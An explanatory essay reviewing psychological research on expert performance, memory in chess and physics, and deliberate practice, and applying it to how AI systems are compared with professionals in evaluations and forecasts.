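# Expert performance, experience and deliberate practice, and what they imply for comparing AI with professionals

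## What counts as an expert

Psychologists define expert performance as reproducibly superior performance on tasks that represent a domain, such as picking the best move in a chess position or reaching the right diagnosis. They compare skilled people with less skilled ones to work out how much of the difference comes from experience, training or talent. Choosing whom to study is difficult because a person can have a licence, a long career and a high reputation and still do the work no better than a colleague without them. Psychologists have therefore argued for decades over what should qualify someone as an expert.

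The same problem now comes up in claims about artificial intelligence. Developers and forecasters compare AI systems with "experts", but they use the word for at least three different groups of people.

### Three bars in claims about AI

OpenAI uses the lowest standard for an expert, that of an experienced professional. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), graders compared AI output with finished work by people the paper calls industry experts. Recruits needed at least four years in the occupation and a résumé that showed recognition, promotion and management responsibility, and then had to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. They averaged 14 years of experience. They are professionals in the sense that they do the work for pay or under a licence, whatever their measured skill. None of the listed criteria ranks them against their colleagues, though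 requiring promotions probably excluded some of the weakest.

A stricter standard is based on rank within a profession. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when artificial general intelligence would exist, defining it as a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote gives a different definition, under which the system must beat "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The panel presumably used the first definition, but anyone quoting the institute's dates should check which definition applies.

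The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, compares AI with top human experts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, give a 35–65% chance that AI "better than top human experts at virtually all tasks" will arrive before 2028. The group's earlier *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) used "at least as good as" instead of "better than" and covered only cognitive tasks.

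If a thousand tax accountants were ranked by how well they do their work, the 90th-percentile bar would be at about 100th place and the top-expert bar close to first. Nobody knows where OpenAI's recruits would rank. They might be near 100th or near 400th, and a model that matched them would have reached "expert level" in either case.

The forecasters' different standards don't explain their disagreement about dates. The institute's median expert expected the 90th-percentile system in 2050, assuming it arrives this century, while Lifland and colleagues give roughly even odds that AI will meet a higher standard before 2028. The panel answered six months earlier, but the two groups plainly also expect different rates of progress.

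### Reputation, credentials and years of service

For most of history, people identified experts by some form of social standing. Ericsson, in *An Introduction to the Second Edition of The Cambridge Handbook of Expertise*, cites Plato's Socrates, who observed that the Athenian assembly sent for builders to advise on buildings and shipwrights to advise on ships, and jeered at anyone else who offered advice. Medieval guilds were somewhat stricter. Most inspected a journeyman's best pieces before admitting him as a master, and some set special tests. Modern professions require a degree, a period of supervised work and a licence.

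K. Anders Ericsson, a psychologist at Florida State University, led a change in how researchers choose experts. Early researchers used the professions' own criteria. *The Influence of Experience and Deliberate Practice on the Development of Superior Expert Performance* (Ericsson, 2006) lists these as reputation, completed education, accumulated knowledge and length of service, usually more than ten years. In medicine and nursing, researchers commonly asked experienced staff to name their best colleagues, which is called peer nomination. They relied on these methods because most occupations had no good way to measure how well people did the work.

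These criteria came under growing criticism in the 1980s. Ericsson (2008), in *Deliberate Practice and Acquisition of Expert Performance*, describes early studies of diagnosis that compared general physicians nominated by their peers as the best with undistinguished physicians. The studies failed to show that the nominated physicians were more accurate. Other researchers reported that some "experts" with long training made no better decisions than less skilled peers, or in some cases than their secretaries. Studies continued to find similar results into the 1990s. Experienced programmers did not always outperform computer science students on programming tasks, and in blind tastings, wine experts were only slightly better than regular wine drinkers at describing wines and telling them apart. Years of service were also a poor guide to performance in medicine and several other professions.

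Ericsson chose these examples to make a case, and one of them is weak by his own standards. Physics professors at Berkeley were not consistently better than students on introductory physics problems, but such problems are hardly what a physics professor is expert in. He also grants that medical specialists diagnose disease far more accurately than advanced medical students, and that chess masters almost always beat recreational players. Credentials and reputation therefore carry a lot of information in some fields and close to none in others, and a researcher can't tell which fields are which without measuring performance.

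Reputation can also survive poor results. Ericsson cites the psychologist James Shanteau, who suggested in 1988 that experts may not need a proven record if they appear confident enough, because clients will keep listening even after their advice turns out badly.

### The expert-performance approach

Ericsson and Smith (1991), in *Prospects and Limits of the Empirical Study of Expertise*, proposed that researchers find a task on which some people are reliably better than others and study those people, rather than start with recognised experts and look at what they do. Their method, now known as the expert-performance approach, has three steps.

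The first step is to capture the superior performance under controlled conditions. A single success is weak evidence of skill, because luck or unusual circumstances may explain it. Professionals are also hard to compare at work, because two of them seldom face the same situation. The ancient Greeks solved this for running by building straight, flat tracks and starting all runners at the same time. In the 1940s, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot solved it for chess by taking critical positions from masters' games and asking every player to choose a move in each. Such tasks are called representative tasks. They are standardised, can be scored, and are close to what skill in the domain consists of.

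Whole games or working days are unsuitable for comparing people's skill, because each person ends up facing different situations. *Uncovering mechanisms in video game research* gives the example of Space Fortress, a game that psychologists use in training studies. A player's first few actions determine which problems come next, so two players' final scores reflect different tests. The solution is to select particular moments from the game or job and test everyone on the same ones.

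Ericsson gives an example from emergency medicine of how this could work in a profession. A researcher films a real scenario from the responsible doctor's point of view and shows it to experienced and less experienced doctors. The film stops at a critical decision point, and each doctor has to say what the staff should do, in the time a doctor would normally have. The researcher picks scenarios in which only one or two actions would not harm the patient, and so can score each answer without relying on anyone's opinion of the doctor. A series of such films gives each doctor a record that others can check.

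A short test of this kind is useful only if its results agree with performance in the real activity. *The Measurement and Development of Professional Performance*, by Ericsson, Perez and colleagues, reports that in chess, 10 to 20 minutes of choosing moves measures a player's skill almost as well as 50 to 200 hours of tournament play.

The second step is to trace the processes behind the performance. Researchers ask people to think aloud while they work, record their eye movements and reaction times, or stop a film partway through and ask what happens next. They must interpret the results carefully, because experienced people differ from beginners in many ways unrelated to skill. Doctors, for instance, have less legible handwriting than other health workers.

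The third step is to find out how people acquired the skill. According to *Esports*, a review of research on competitive video gaming, researchers usually do this with questionnaires, interviews and logbooks about past practice, along with training experiments. Ericsson's answer was deliberate practice, which is individual training that a teacher designs around specific weaknesses. This is the most disputed part of his work.

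The order of the steps matters because if the supposed experts perform no better than anyone else, there is nothing for the later steps to explain. Under this approach, a field may employ thousands of professionals and contain no expert performers. If no stock-picker reliably beats the others, for example, then stock-picking has people with experience and reputation but no expert performers.

Psychologists who reject Ericsson's account of practice mostly accept his definition of expertise. In *Domain General Models of Expertise*, Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald (2019) give general mental ability a larger role than Ericsson did, but they also treat expertise as a person's objective level of performance and warn that reputation does not ensure it. Ullén, Hambrick and Mosing (2016) describe the same preference for objective measures over ratings, credentials and educational level.

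There is less agreement about whom experts should be compared with. Many studies compare them with novices, people with little or no training in the domain. This makes for large differences but leaves out everyone in between. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* recommends sampling people from the whole range of skill.

### Eminence, recognition and intuition

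Expert performance is also different from eminence. *Beyond 10,000 Hours* (Harwell and Southwick, 2021) recounts a 2016 interview in which the television host Larry King asked Ericsson whether Leonardo DiCaprio, Serena Williams and Steve Jobs were experts. Ericsson answered that one can be an expert because people say so, but that he was interested in people who can objectively demonstrate superior performance. Williams clearly meets that standard, since she won many matches under the same rules as her opponents. A sprinter can similarly run fast again on another day and another track. Jobs, however, is eminent for a few products that were each launched once, and no one can rerun the launch of the iPhone with a different chief executive. Ericsson argues that when fame comes from a few unique works, researchers can rarely identify what produced them.

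Some scholars think this definition leaves out too much. Reviewers of the proposal for the first Cambridge handbook, which Ericsson edited, objected to his narrow focus on measured performance, and the book became a handbook of "expertise and expert performance" to include people whom society recognises as experts. The wider usage is reasonable because in many fields outsiders can't judge the work and no agreed score exists, so peers' judgement is the best evidence available. Ericsson replied that peers may respond to popularity, seniority or the number of talks a colleague has given, and that people endorsed by their peers have sometimes done no better than novices on tasks central to the job. He still allowed the social definition in the handbook, but asked each author to state whether the "experts" in a cited study had earned the name by social criteria, long experience or measured performance.

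The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart raised a different objection in *Mind Over Machine* (1986), which sets out a five-stage model of skill. The novice follows rules regardless of context, like a learner driver who changes gear at a fixed speed. The advanced beginner starts to notice things the rules don't cover, such as the sound of the engine. The competent performer chooses a goal and plans towards it. The proficient performer sees at once what matters in a situation but still has to think about what to do. The expert also sees what to do, without deliberating. The Dreyfuses wrote that in normal conditions "experts don't solve problems and don't make decisions"; they do what usually works. Patricia Benner applied the model to nursing, where it supported the view that the best nurses act on an intuition they can't fully put into words.

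An expert in this sense need not be better than other people. The Dreyfuses thought that almost every beginning driver could eventually become an expert.

Ericsson replied that differences between doctors show up in difficult cases. Almost anyone can treat an otherwise healthy adult for a cold, he argued, but some doctors get better results than their colleagues with rare diseases, poor prognoses, and patients who have several illnesses and take several drugs. He also replied that people with measurably superior performance can usually report what they were thinking. A chess master can explain a choice of move and then recall where nearly every piece stood after the board is taken away. In his view, most people stop improving once their work becomes effortless routine.

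The two sides are partly addressing different questions. The Dreyfuses describe what it is like to act with skill, and Ericsson asks who does the job better, so they could both be right about the same nurse. But comparing a person with a machine requires a score, and only Ericsson's definition supplies one. Its drawback is that a test made up of hard cases is good at separating strong performers from weak ones but is a poor guide to how they perform on an ordinary day, when most of the patients have colds.

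### Reliability, variance explained and the human baseline

Reliability is the degree to which a measure gives the same result when repeated. A bathroom scale that shows 70 kilograms and then 76 for the same person has low reliability. A test of only two chess positions also has low reliability, because one lucky guess counts for half the score.

A correlation describes how closely two measures go together. It runs from −1 through 0 (no relation) to 1 (perfect agreement in rank and spacing), and its square gives the variance explained, the share of the differences between people that goes with a given factor. In a large US Department of Defense project, trained observers scored soldiers on hands-on samples of their actual jobs, and researchers compared these scores with their supervisors' ratings of them. Ericsson and colleagues report an average correlation of around 0.2, so the ratings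 accounted for about 4% (0.2 squared) of the differences in hands-on performance.

Low reliability makes correlations look smaller than they are. In the standard formula, the observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose that practice and skill truly correlate at 0.6, that the skill test has a reliability of 0.8, and that people's memories of how much they practised have a reliability of 0.5. The observed correlation will then be about 0.38, so measurement error alone reduces the variance explained from 36% to 14%.

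A human baseline is the score, time or work product of people on the tasks a model gets, used for comparison. The bars in current AI claims require very different baselines. OpenAI's bar requires only hiring experienced people and collecting their work. The 90th-percentile bar requires measuring a good part of an occupation reliably enough to identify the top tenth, and employers' existing ratings may not be reliable enough for that. With a correlation of 0.2 between supervisors' ratings and hands-on test scores, and both normally distributed, only about one in six of the soldiers rated in the top tenth would also score in the top tenth on the test, compared with one in ten by chance.

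## Laboratory comparisons of experts and novices

Tournament results give every regular chess player a numerical Elo rating, so supervisors don't need to rate them. In the United States, a "class A" player has 1,800 to 1,999 points and a master has at least 2,200. Much of the early laboratory work on expertise used chess because researchers could recruit people of known strength.

### Choosing a move and remembering the board

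De Groot had the players in his move-choosing test think aloud. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, report that he found masters considered about as many possibilities as weaker players, perhaps fewer, and searched to about the same depth. But masters thought of good moves to begin with, while weaker players spent much of their time working out the consequences of bad ones. According to *Expertise-dependent perceptual performance in chess tasks with varying complexity*, the grandmasters also reached their better moves sooner, though critics have objected to de Groot's small sample, his statistics and his choice of participants.

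He found a much larger difference in memory. He showed players an unfamiliar position from a master game for 2 to 15 seconds, removed it and asked them to rebuild it on an empty board. Gobet (1998) reports in *Expert Memory* that the grandmaster placed 93% of the pieces correctly, while the weakest player, who was roughly class A, placed barely 50%.

Chase and Simon repeated the test with three people: a master, a class A player and a beginner. Each saw positions with 24 to 26 pieces for five seconds. On average the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the class A player eight and the beginner four. When the researchers arranged the same pieces at random, the master lost his advantage completely, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. The master's advantage therefore depended on the pieces standing where chess players tend to put them, not on a better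 memory in general.

The master might still have been remembering particular games. Chase and Simon could check this with another nine positions, taken from a puzzle book. He recognised four of them, each within a second. He recalled 83% of the pieces in those four and 79% in the other five, so knowing the game made almost no difference.

Other researchers found the same pattern in programming and bridge. Chase and Ericsson (1982), in *Skill and Working Memory*, describe a study by Ben Shneiderman in which the most experienced programmers recalled about 18 lines of a real program but only six when the lines were in random order. Bridge experts could remember a hand almost perfectly after a few seconds if the cards were arranged by suit and rank, but did poorly if they were not.

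### Sorting physics problems

Memory tests show that experts take in familiar material quickly, but not what they see in it. Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, studied this with a sorting task. They took 24 mechanics problems from a standard textbook, three from each of eight chapters, and typed each on a card. The experts were eight advanced PhD students, and the novices were eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics. Each participant sorted the cards, without using pencil and paper, according to how they would solve the problems.

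The experts and novices sorted the problems into about the same number of piles, averaging 8.4 and 8.6, and both groups nearly reproduced their piles when asked to sort again. The experts were slower on the first sort, taking 45 seconds per problem against 30 for the novices.

The novices sorted the problems into piles by the objects in them, while the experts used the physical law needed to solve them. All eight novices put together two problems about rotating discs, and seven put together two about blocks on an inclined plane. Six of the eight experts paired problems that looked nothing alike but could both be solved with the conservation of energy, and six did the same for two that called for Newton's second law.

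Chi and colleagues then wrote 20 new problems in which objects and laws varied separately. Two of the problems differed only in the final question, which changed the law needed to answer it. A novice who had taken one mechanics course sorted entirely by appearance. He labelled two problems "conservation of energy" because their wording mentioned energy, although both required conservation of momentum. A physics professor disagreed with the researchers' classification of only one problem, but he had already spent considerable time thinking about how to solve the problems.

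The second study reports results for individual sorters, and the first had only 16 people. Mason and Singh, in *Assessing expertise in introductory physics using categorization task*, gave a similar task to three introductory classes of more than a hundred students each and compared them with physics graduate students. Skill varied widely within both groups, and the better introductory students overlapped considerably with the graduate students. People do differ in whether they sort by objects or by laws, but years of study only roughly predict which they will do.

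### The digit-span trainee

Chess masters and physicists already have their skill when they come to the laboratory. William Chase and Ericsson instead trained a volunteer with an ordinary memory, known as SF, and recorded how his memory became exceptional. They read him random digits at one per second, and he had to repeat them in order. The next list was one digit longer if he was correct and one digit shorter if he made an error. Like most people, SF began with a span of about seven digits.

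Chase and Ericsson (1979), in *A Mnemonic System for Digit Span*, report that their subject reached a digit span of 70 after 18 months and about 200 hours of practice. His record after 264 sessions was 82 digits, an improvement of more than 1,000%. No one in the earlier literature had gone much beyond 20.

SF's reports after each trial explain most of this. He was a good long-distance runner and turned groups of three or four digits into running times. He remembered 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. When the digits didn't make a plausible time, he used ages or dates, so he remembered 893 as the age of a very old man, 89.3 years.

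If SF could hold seven items, coding digits as running times in groups of four should have taken him no further than 28 digits. He got further by deciding in advance how to divide each list into groups within larger groups, and attaching each running time to a place in this plan, which Chase and Ericsson call a retrieval structure. At recall he went through the plan place by place. Another trainee, who worked independently for about a hundred hours, invented elaborate codes from dates and times of day but never developed a retrieval structure, and she got stuck at about 18 digits. The researchers taught SF's system to a second runner, who reached 68.

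After three months of practice, the researchers switched SF from digits to letters for one session. His span fell to about six.

### Chunks, templates and long-term working memory

Psychologists have proposed several explanations for these results, including Chase and Simon's own chunking theory. A chunk is a group of pieces that a player recognises as one unit, such as a castled king behind its pawns. Chase and Simon identified chunks by timing players as they put pieces back on the board. Pieces placed within two seconds of each other usually defended one another, stood side by side or shared a colour, while pieces separated by a longer pause were related about as often as expected by chance.

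According to the theory, a player looking at a board first notices a few features, which lead to a matching pattern in long-term memory. The player then holds a pointer to that pattern in short-term memory, which has room for about seven items whatever the player's skill. Each pointer lets the player recall a whole group of pieces. A beginner has to use one item for each piece, so a master can store far more of the board before running out of room. Estimates of how many patterns a master knows range from 10,000 to 100,000. Many of these patterns also bring a suitable move to mind, which would explain why de Groot's masters found good moves without searching more.

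Two findings did not fit chunking theory well. Chase and Simon had expected all three players to recall a similar number of chunks, but the master averaged 7.7 per middle-game position and the other two fewer than six. The psychologist Neil Charness then made players wait 30 seconds before rebuilding the board and gave some of them another task during the wait. This kind of distraction wipes out short-term memory for nonsense syllables, but Gobet reports that the chess players' recall fell by only 6 to 8%. They must have stored part of the position in long-term memory during the five seconds they saw the board, although chunking theory holds that learning a new chunk takes about eight seconds.

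Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon answered with template theory. It keeps the idea of chunks and adds that a chunk grows into a template when a player has often studied that type of position. The template has a fixed core of perhaps a dozen pieces and open slots for details that vary between games, such as the position of a bishop or White's likely plan. Filling a slot takes less than a second because the structure is already there. A master who sees a position from a familiar opening therefore needs only one template and a few details.

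Ericsson and Walter Kintsch built on the digit-span work to propose long-term working memory instead. In their account, experts learn to store new information directly in long-term memory, along with cues they can reproduce later to retrieve it. SF's use of running times and a plan for each list is the model case. For chess, they suggested a retrieval structure that works as a mental board, on which a strong player can store individual pieces by square.

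These theories make different predictions about scrambled boards. If masters rely on chunks or templates, they should keep a small advantage, because a few familiar groups will turn up by chance and masters, who know more patterns, will spot more of them. If masters can store any piece on a mental board, they should keep a large advantage. A third view, that masters remember a position by its general meaning, predicts no advantage, since a random board has no meaning.

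Chase and Simon's result seemed to favour the last of these, and textbooks repeated it for two decades. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) collected 13 experiments that had used random boards, usually only as a control. The strongest group beat the weakest in 12 of them, which would happen by chance about twice in a thousand times. The exception was Chase and Simon's own study, in which the master did slightly worse than the beginner. Across the experiments, players rated 400 points higher recalled about one more piece on random boards and about five more on boards from real games.

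The small advantage also appears outside chess. *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) found an average correlation of 0.41 between skill and recall of random material among 903 people in games, music, programming and other fields. Small studies with weak results seem to have gone unpublished, and correcting for this lowers the correlation to 0.29. At that level, skill accounts for about 8% of the variation in recall.

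These results fit chunks and templates best. They count heavily against the mental board, which would also require players to take in a full position at about 160 milliseconds per piece, whereas SF and other trained memorisers needed around a second per item. But Gobet helped to invent template theory, and he concedes that long-term working memory remains viable if players store patterns in their retrieval structure instead of single pieces. That version is hard to tell apart from chunking. In *The Role of Long-Term Working Memory and Template Theory in Contemporary Expertise*, Delaney (2018), who has published with Ericsson, agrees that their side never turned long-term working memory theory into a model with definite predictions. He suspects that researchers may need both accounts, or a new one.

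The theories' points of agreement matter more than their differences when comparing people with machines. According to all of them, experts have the same basic memory limits as everyone else and get around them with knowledge or techniques acquired in one field.

### How far an expert's advantage extends

Researchers call this domain specificity. In a Russian study from 1927, chess masters took a battery of psychological tests and did better than other people only on the tests that involved chess material. *Are the Advantages of Chess Expertise on Visuo-Spatial Working Memory Capacity Domain Specific or Domain General?* (2022) identifies the chessboard display itself as an essential part of the memory effect, and says the advantage may extend to some material on a board that isn't strictly chess.

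Expertise is also specific within a field. *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* describes work by Merim Bilalić and colleagues on players who specialise in particular openings. These players were much better at recalling positions and finding good moves when the positions came from openings they played. The gap was one standard deviation of chess skill, enough for grandmasters to play like ordinary masters outside their own openings.

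Expectations can also affect what people remember. In an experiment that Chase and Ericsson describe, people learned go and gomoku, two games played with the same stones on the same board. The researchers showed them one arrangement twice, rotating it and swapping the colours between showings so that nobody noticed the repetition. When people believed they were looking at a go position, they remembered the stones that mattered in go almost twice as well as those that mattered in gomoku. The reverse was true when they believed it was a gomoku position.

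Experts may still be above average outside their field. *Checking the academic selection argument* (Sala, Burgoyne and colleagues, 2017) pooled earlier studies and found that chess players outperform non-players on cognitive skills related to intelligence. Brighter people may be more likely to take up chess or to stay with it, so the result doesn't show that chess improves thinking in general. But a good chess player is probably somewhat above average on a reasoning test, though much further above average at chess.

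One good score is therefore weak evidence of wide competence, even in a person, and how weak depends on how the person acquired the skill being tested. Among ordinary players, memory for chess positions is a good sign of playing strength, because almost everyone who has that memory got it by playing. But Delaney mentions a woman with no experience of chess whom Ericsson and a colleague trained for 50 hours to memorise positions. She learned to reconstruct them, but the skill was useless for playing the game, so a researcher who knew only her recall score would have badly overestimated her playing strength.

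The same mistake is easy to make with a language model. A professional exam samples a small part of what a doctor or lawyer must be able to do, and it works as a licence partly because candidates have usually learned the rest by the time they take it. A model may have reached the same score in a different way, for example by training on thousands of similar questions. Its score still measures how well it answers the exam questions, but its other abilities need separate tests.

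### Changing familiar problems

Researchers can find out what a good score depends on by changing only one property of the test material, such as the arrangement of pieces on a chessboard, and measuring how far performance falls. The method works on any person or machine because it doesn't require access to their internal processes.

The meaning of a fall in performance depends on what was changed. Scrambling removes the structure of the domain, so a fall shows that the test-taker was using that structure. Chi and colleagues kept the objects in a physics problem and changed the law that solves it, which identifies anyone who answers by appearance. Gobet and Simon kept the underlying problem and changed its appearance by reflecting chess positions, for instance by swapping left and right. Recall got worse even though the relations between the pieces stayed the same, which suggests that players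 store where patterns occur on the board as well as how the pieces relate to each other.

Researchers have altered exam questions for language models in a similar way. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 68 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", which then became the right choice. Accuracy fell for all six models they tested, by 9 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and by 38 for Llama 3.3 70B. In mathematics, Gulati, Miranda and colleagues (2025), in *Putnam-AXIOM*, changed the variables and constants in problems from the Putnam competition for university students. The best model they tested, OpenAI's o1-preview, solved 41.9% of the original problems, and its accuracy fell by 19.6 points on the altered ones. Far stronger models have since replaced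 all of these, so the figures are a poor guide to current systems.

Neither study gave the altered questions to people, which makes the results harder to interpret. Chase and Simon could judge the effect of scrambling on a master because they also had a beginner try the same boards. A doctor who faces "None of the other answers" has to rule out every other option and can't just recognise the right one, so doctors would probably also lose some marks. Suppose a model falls from 90% to 70% and doctors fall from 80% to 72% on the same changes. Eight of the model's 20 lost points could reflect harder questions, and only the other 12 would suggest that the model relies on familiar wording more than doctors do. Changing the numbers in a mathematics problem may also make the arithmetic harder.

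A fall in performance doesn't show that the original skill was fake. Chess masters lose most of their advantage in remembering positions when the pieces are placed at random, but they still beat nearly everyone at chess, because random positions don't occur in real games. A grandmaster who plays worse in an unfamiliar opening has a more worrying weakness, since opponents choose openings and will look for ones the grandmaster plays badly. For a model in professional use, the changes worth testing are those that the job will produce, such as a patient with textbook symptoms and an unusual drug history, or a contract with one clause out of its normal place.

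### Small samples, short tasks and clear answers

The random-board result shows how small samples can mislead. Three players were enough to reveal the difference on real positions because it was very large, but they could not have revealed a difference one-fifth as large. Detecting that takes about 25 times as many participants, if people vary equally in both tasks. Researchers and textbook writers nevertheless treated seeing no difference on random boards as evidence that there was none. Readers of AI evaluations can make the same error when a model and a handful of professionals get similar scores.

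Later chess studies are larger but also have gaps. *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill* (Gong, Ericsson and Moxley, 2015) compared 25 rated players with 25 people who couldn't correctly describe how a knight or a pawn moves. The size of a player's largest chunk increased with rating, as chunking theory predicts. But the strongest participant was rated 2,166, so the study included no masters.

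The tasks are also very short. A chess player in these experiments looks at a board for five seconds, and a physicist spends less than a minute on each card without solving anything. Short tasks improve reliability because a researcher can give everyone the same material many times, but they favour whatever people can do at a glance. They don't test planning, checking one's work or recovering from a mistake over several days.

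The domains are also unusual in that answers are easy to check. A chess piece is either on the right square or it isn't, and whoever sets a mechanics problem knows which law solves it. Two good lawyers may give a client different advice, and it may take years to find out who was right, if anyone ever does. The laboratory evidence for fast pattern recognition comes mostly from games, textbook science and programming, and it applies to such advice only by analogy.

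## Practice histories and how much they explain

SF's trainers could watch his skill develop because he started with an ordinary memory in their laboratory. Violinists and chess masters take a decade or more to acquire their skill, mostly unobserved by researchers, so psychologists have to ask them later how they practised. In a practice-history study, people estimate how many hours they practised in each year of their lives, and a researcher compares the totals with their current performance. Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Romer (1993), in *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance*, used such histories to argue that differences in practice largely account for differences in the level of skill people reach, a claim psychologists have disputed ever since.

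### Work, play and deliberate practice

Ericsson and colleagues sorted activities in a field into work, play and deliberate practice. Work includes paid services, competitions and public performances, which people do for outside rewards. Play has no goal beyond enjoyment. Deliberate practice consists of tasks that a teacher designs to improve a learner's performance. The learner concentrates on a task of suitable difficulty, finds out at once how each attempt went and tries again. The teacher decides when to move on to a harder one.

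People learn less from work than one might expect. Mistakes on the job have serious consequences, so people stay with methods they already trust. Chances to correct a weakness are also rare. A baseball batter may face only 5 to 15 pitches in a three-hour game, and perhaps one or two of them test a particular weakness. In a practice session of the same length, the batter can face several hundred pitches.

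Long experience doesn't take people to their limit. Ericsson and colleagues cite a study in which typesetters with about ten years' experience improved by 58% to 97% over 20 weeks when a bonus scheme rewarded better work. Some of that gain probably came from extra effort rather than new skill, but ten years of daily work had still left a lot of room for improvement.

The theory's main premise, the monotonic benefits assumption, is that people perform better the more time they have spent on deliberate practice. Each hour need not bring the same improvement. In laboratory studies of speed, performance tends to follow a power law, in which the time a task takes falls by a similar percentage each time total practice doubles. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 hours would then reduce that time by about the same percentage as going from 4,000 to 8,000.

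Ericsson and colleagues cite limits on resources, motivation and effort to explain why so few people practise a great deal, even if more practice always helps. Children need lessons, equipment and transport, and one estimate from the 1980s put the cost to the parents of a national-level swimmer at over $5,000 a year. Practice also brings no immediate reward, so people do it only if they care about improving. Athletes train much less in the off-season, for instance. Practice is also tiring, and training studies have found reduced benefits beyond two hours a day and almost no benefit beyond four.

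Ericsson and colleagues concluded that late starters can't catch up with people who began earlier and have practised as much as they can sustain. They accepted that height and body size are inherited and matter in some sports, and that people may inherit a temperament that helps them practise. Otherwise they rejected any important role for innate talent.

### Violinists and pianists in Berlin

If the theory is right, better musicians should have practised more, even when everyone in the comparison has played for at least ten years. Ericsson and colleagues tested this at the Music Academy of West Berlin. The professors nominated students who might become international soloists, and ten of these students took part as the "best" violinists. The professors also named a larger group of good violinists, and the researchers chose ten who matched the best violinists in age and sex. Another ten came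 from the music education department, which had lower entry standards and mainly trained teachers.

By age 18, the best violinists had practised alone for an average of 7,410 hours, the good violinists for 5,301 and the future teachers for 3,420. Ten middle-aged members of two leading Berlin orchestras recalled an average of 7,336 hours by that age, about the same as the best students.

The violinists also rated 22 activities for improving their playing and for enjoyment. Twenty-seven of the 30 gave practicing alone the highest rating for improving their playing. Its average enjoyment rating was 7.2 out of 10, slightly above the average activity, so there was less support for the prediction that practice isn't enjoyable.

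Ericsson distrusted criteria like professors' nominations in other professions, but competition results support the nominations here. The best violinists averaged 2.9 successful entries, the good violinists 0.6 and the future teachers 0.2.

The practice totals rely on memory, and the researchers could check only the students' estimates of current practice, which may be more accurate than their memories of childhood. All 30 students kept a diary for a week, and their estimates of current weekly practice were about five hours higher than their diaries showed. Many gave a multiple of seven, apparently because they multiplied their daily goal by seven. Still, estimates and diaries correlated at 0.74, and the three groups overestimated by similar amounts.

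The groups' practice hours also overlap a lot, which the averages don't show. The published test statistics imply a standard deviation of about 2,200 hours within each group. If the hours follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen "good" violinist would have practised more than a randomly chosen "best" one about one time in four. This overlap is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody can catch up.

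The second Berlin study compared 12 advanced piano students with 12 amateurs of the same average age. By 18, the students had practised alone for 7,606 hours and the amateurs for 1,606. The researchers measured skill directly by having the pianists play sequences of nine keystrokes as fast and accurately as they could, with one hand or both. Accumulated practice explained about 75% of the variance in their performance. The two groups did equally well on a reaction-time test and a general test of perceptual speed, so the students' advantage was specific to the piano. But the 75% is high partly because the study included nobody between casual amateurs and future professionals.

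### The 10,000-hour rule

By age 20, the best violinists in Berlin had practised alone for about 10,000 hours on average. In his 2008 book *Outliers*, the journalist Malcolm Gladwell called this "the magic number" for true expertise, and the idea became widely known as the 10,000-hour rule.

The violin study doesn't support a 10,000-hour rule. Ten thousand hours was a group average, so some of the best violinists had practised less, and all of them were still students. The average also depends on the age chosen, and at 18 it was 7,410 hours. Ericsson and Harwell (2019), in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, add that Gladwell counted public performances and other work as practice and never used the term "deliberate practice". Ericsson estimated that winning an international piano competition takes about 25,000 hours.

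Some skills take far less time. SF's 200 hours were enough for a record digit span because hardly anyone else had trained for the task. The hours required depend on how many rivals someone has and how long they have trained.

The hours of practice needed also depend on the person. Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020), in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, describe a study of 90 members of a Buenos Aires chess club, in which players who became masters reported between 3,016 and 23,608 hours of practice before doing so. Hambrick and colleagues also point out that Ericsson, like Gladwell, had simplified when he wrote in the *Harvard Business Review* that even the most gifted performers need at least ten years, or 10,000 hours, of intense training to win international competitions.

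### A replication in Cleveland

Ericsson's interviewers may have known which violinists the professors considered best, and they told the participants the purpose of the study. Either could have led the best violinists to report more practice. To guard against this, Macnamara and Maitra (2019), in *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, repeated the study double-blind, so the interviewers didn't know which group a violinist belonged to and the violinists didn't know that there were groups. They also preregistered the study, which means they published their hypotheses and planned analyses before looking at the data.

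The researchers took more than four years to recruit 39 violinists. Professors at the Cleveland Institute of Music nominated 24 potential soloists, of whom 13 agreed to take part. The professors also named good violinists, and the researchers chose 13 of them. Another 13, who were less accomplished, came from the neighbouring music department at Case Western Reserve University. By age 18, the potential soloists had practised alone for an average of 8,224 hours, the good violinists for 9,844 and the less accomplished for 4,558.

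The less accomplished players had again practised much less than the others, but the best violinists had practised 1,620 hours less than the good ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 5,200 hours less for the best violinists to about 2,000 hours more. The gap in the Berlin study, 2,109 hours in favour of the best, is just outside that range.

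Macnamara and Maitra also report a smaller overall effect. Differences between the groups accounted for 26% of the variance in accumulated practice, compared with 48% in Berlin. But the Berlin figure pools the top two groups and compares them with the future teachers, while the Cleveland figure keeps all three groups separate. The test statistics published in 1993 imply about 38% for the three separate Berlin groups. The confidence interval for the Cleveland figure extends from 3% to 44%, so the overall effect may not have shrunk at all. The order of the top two groups is stronger evidence against the original study.

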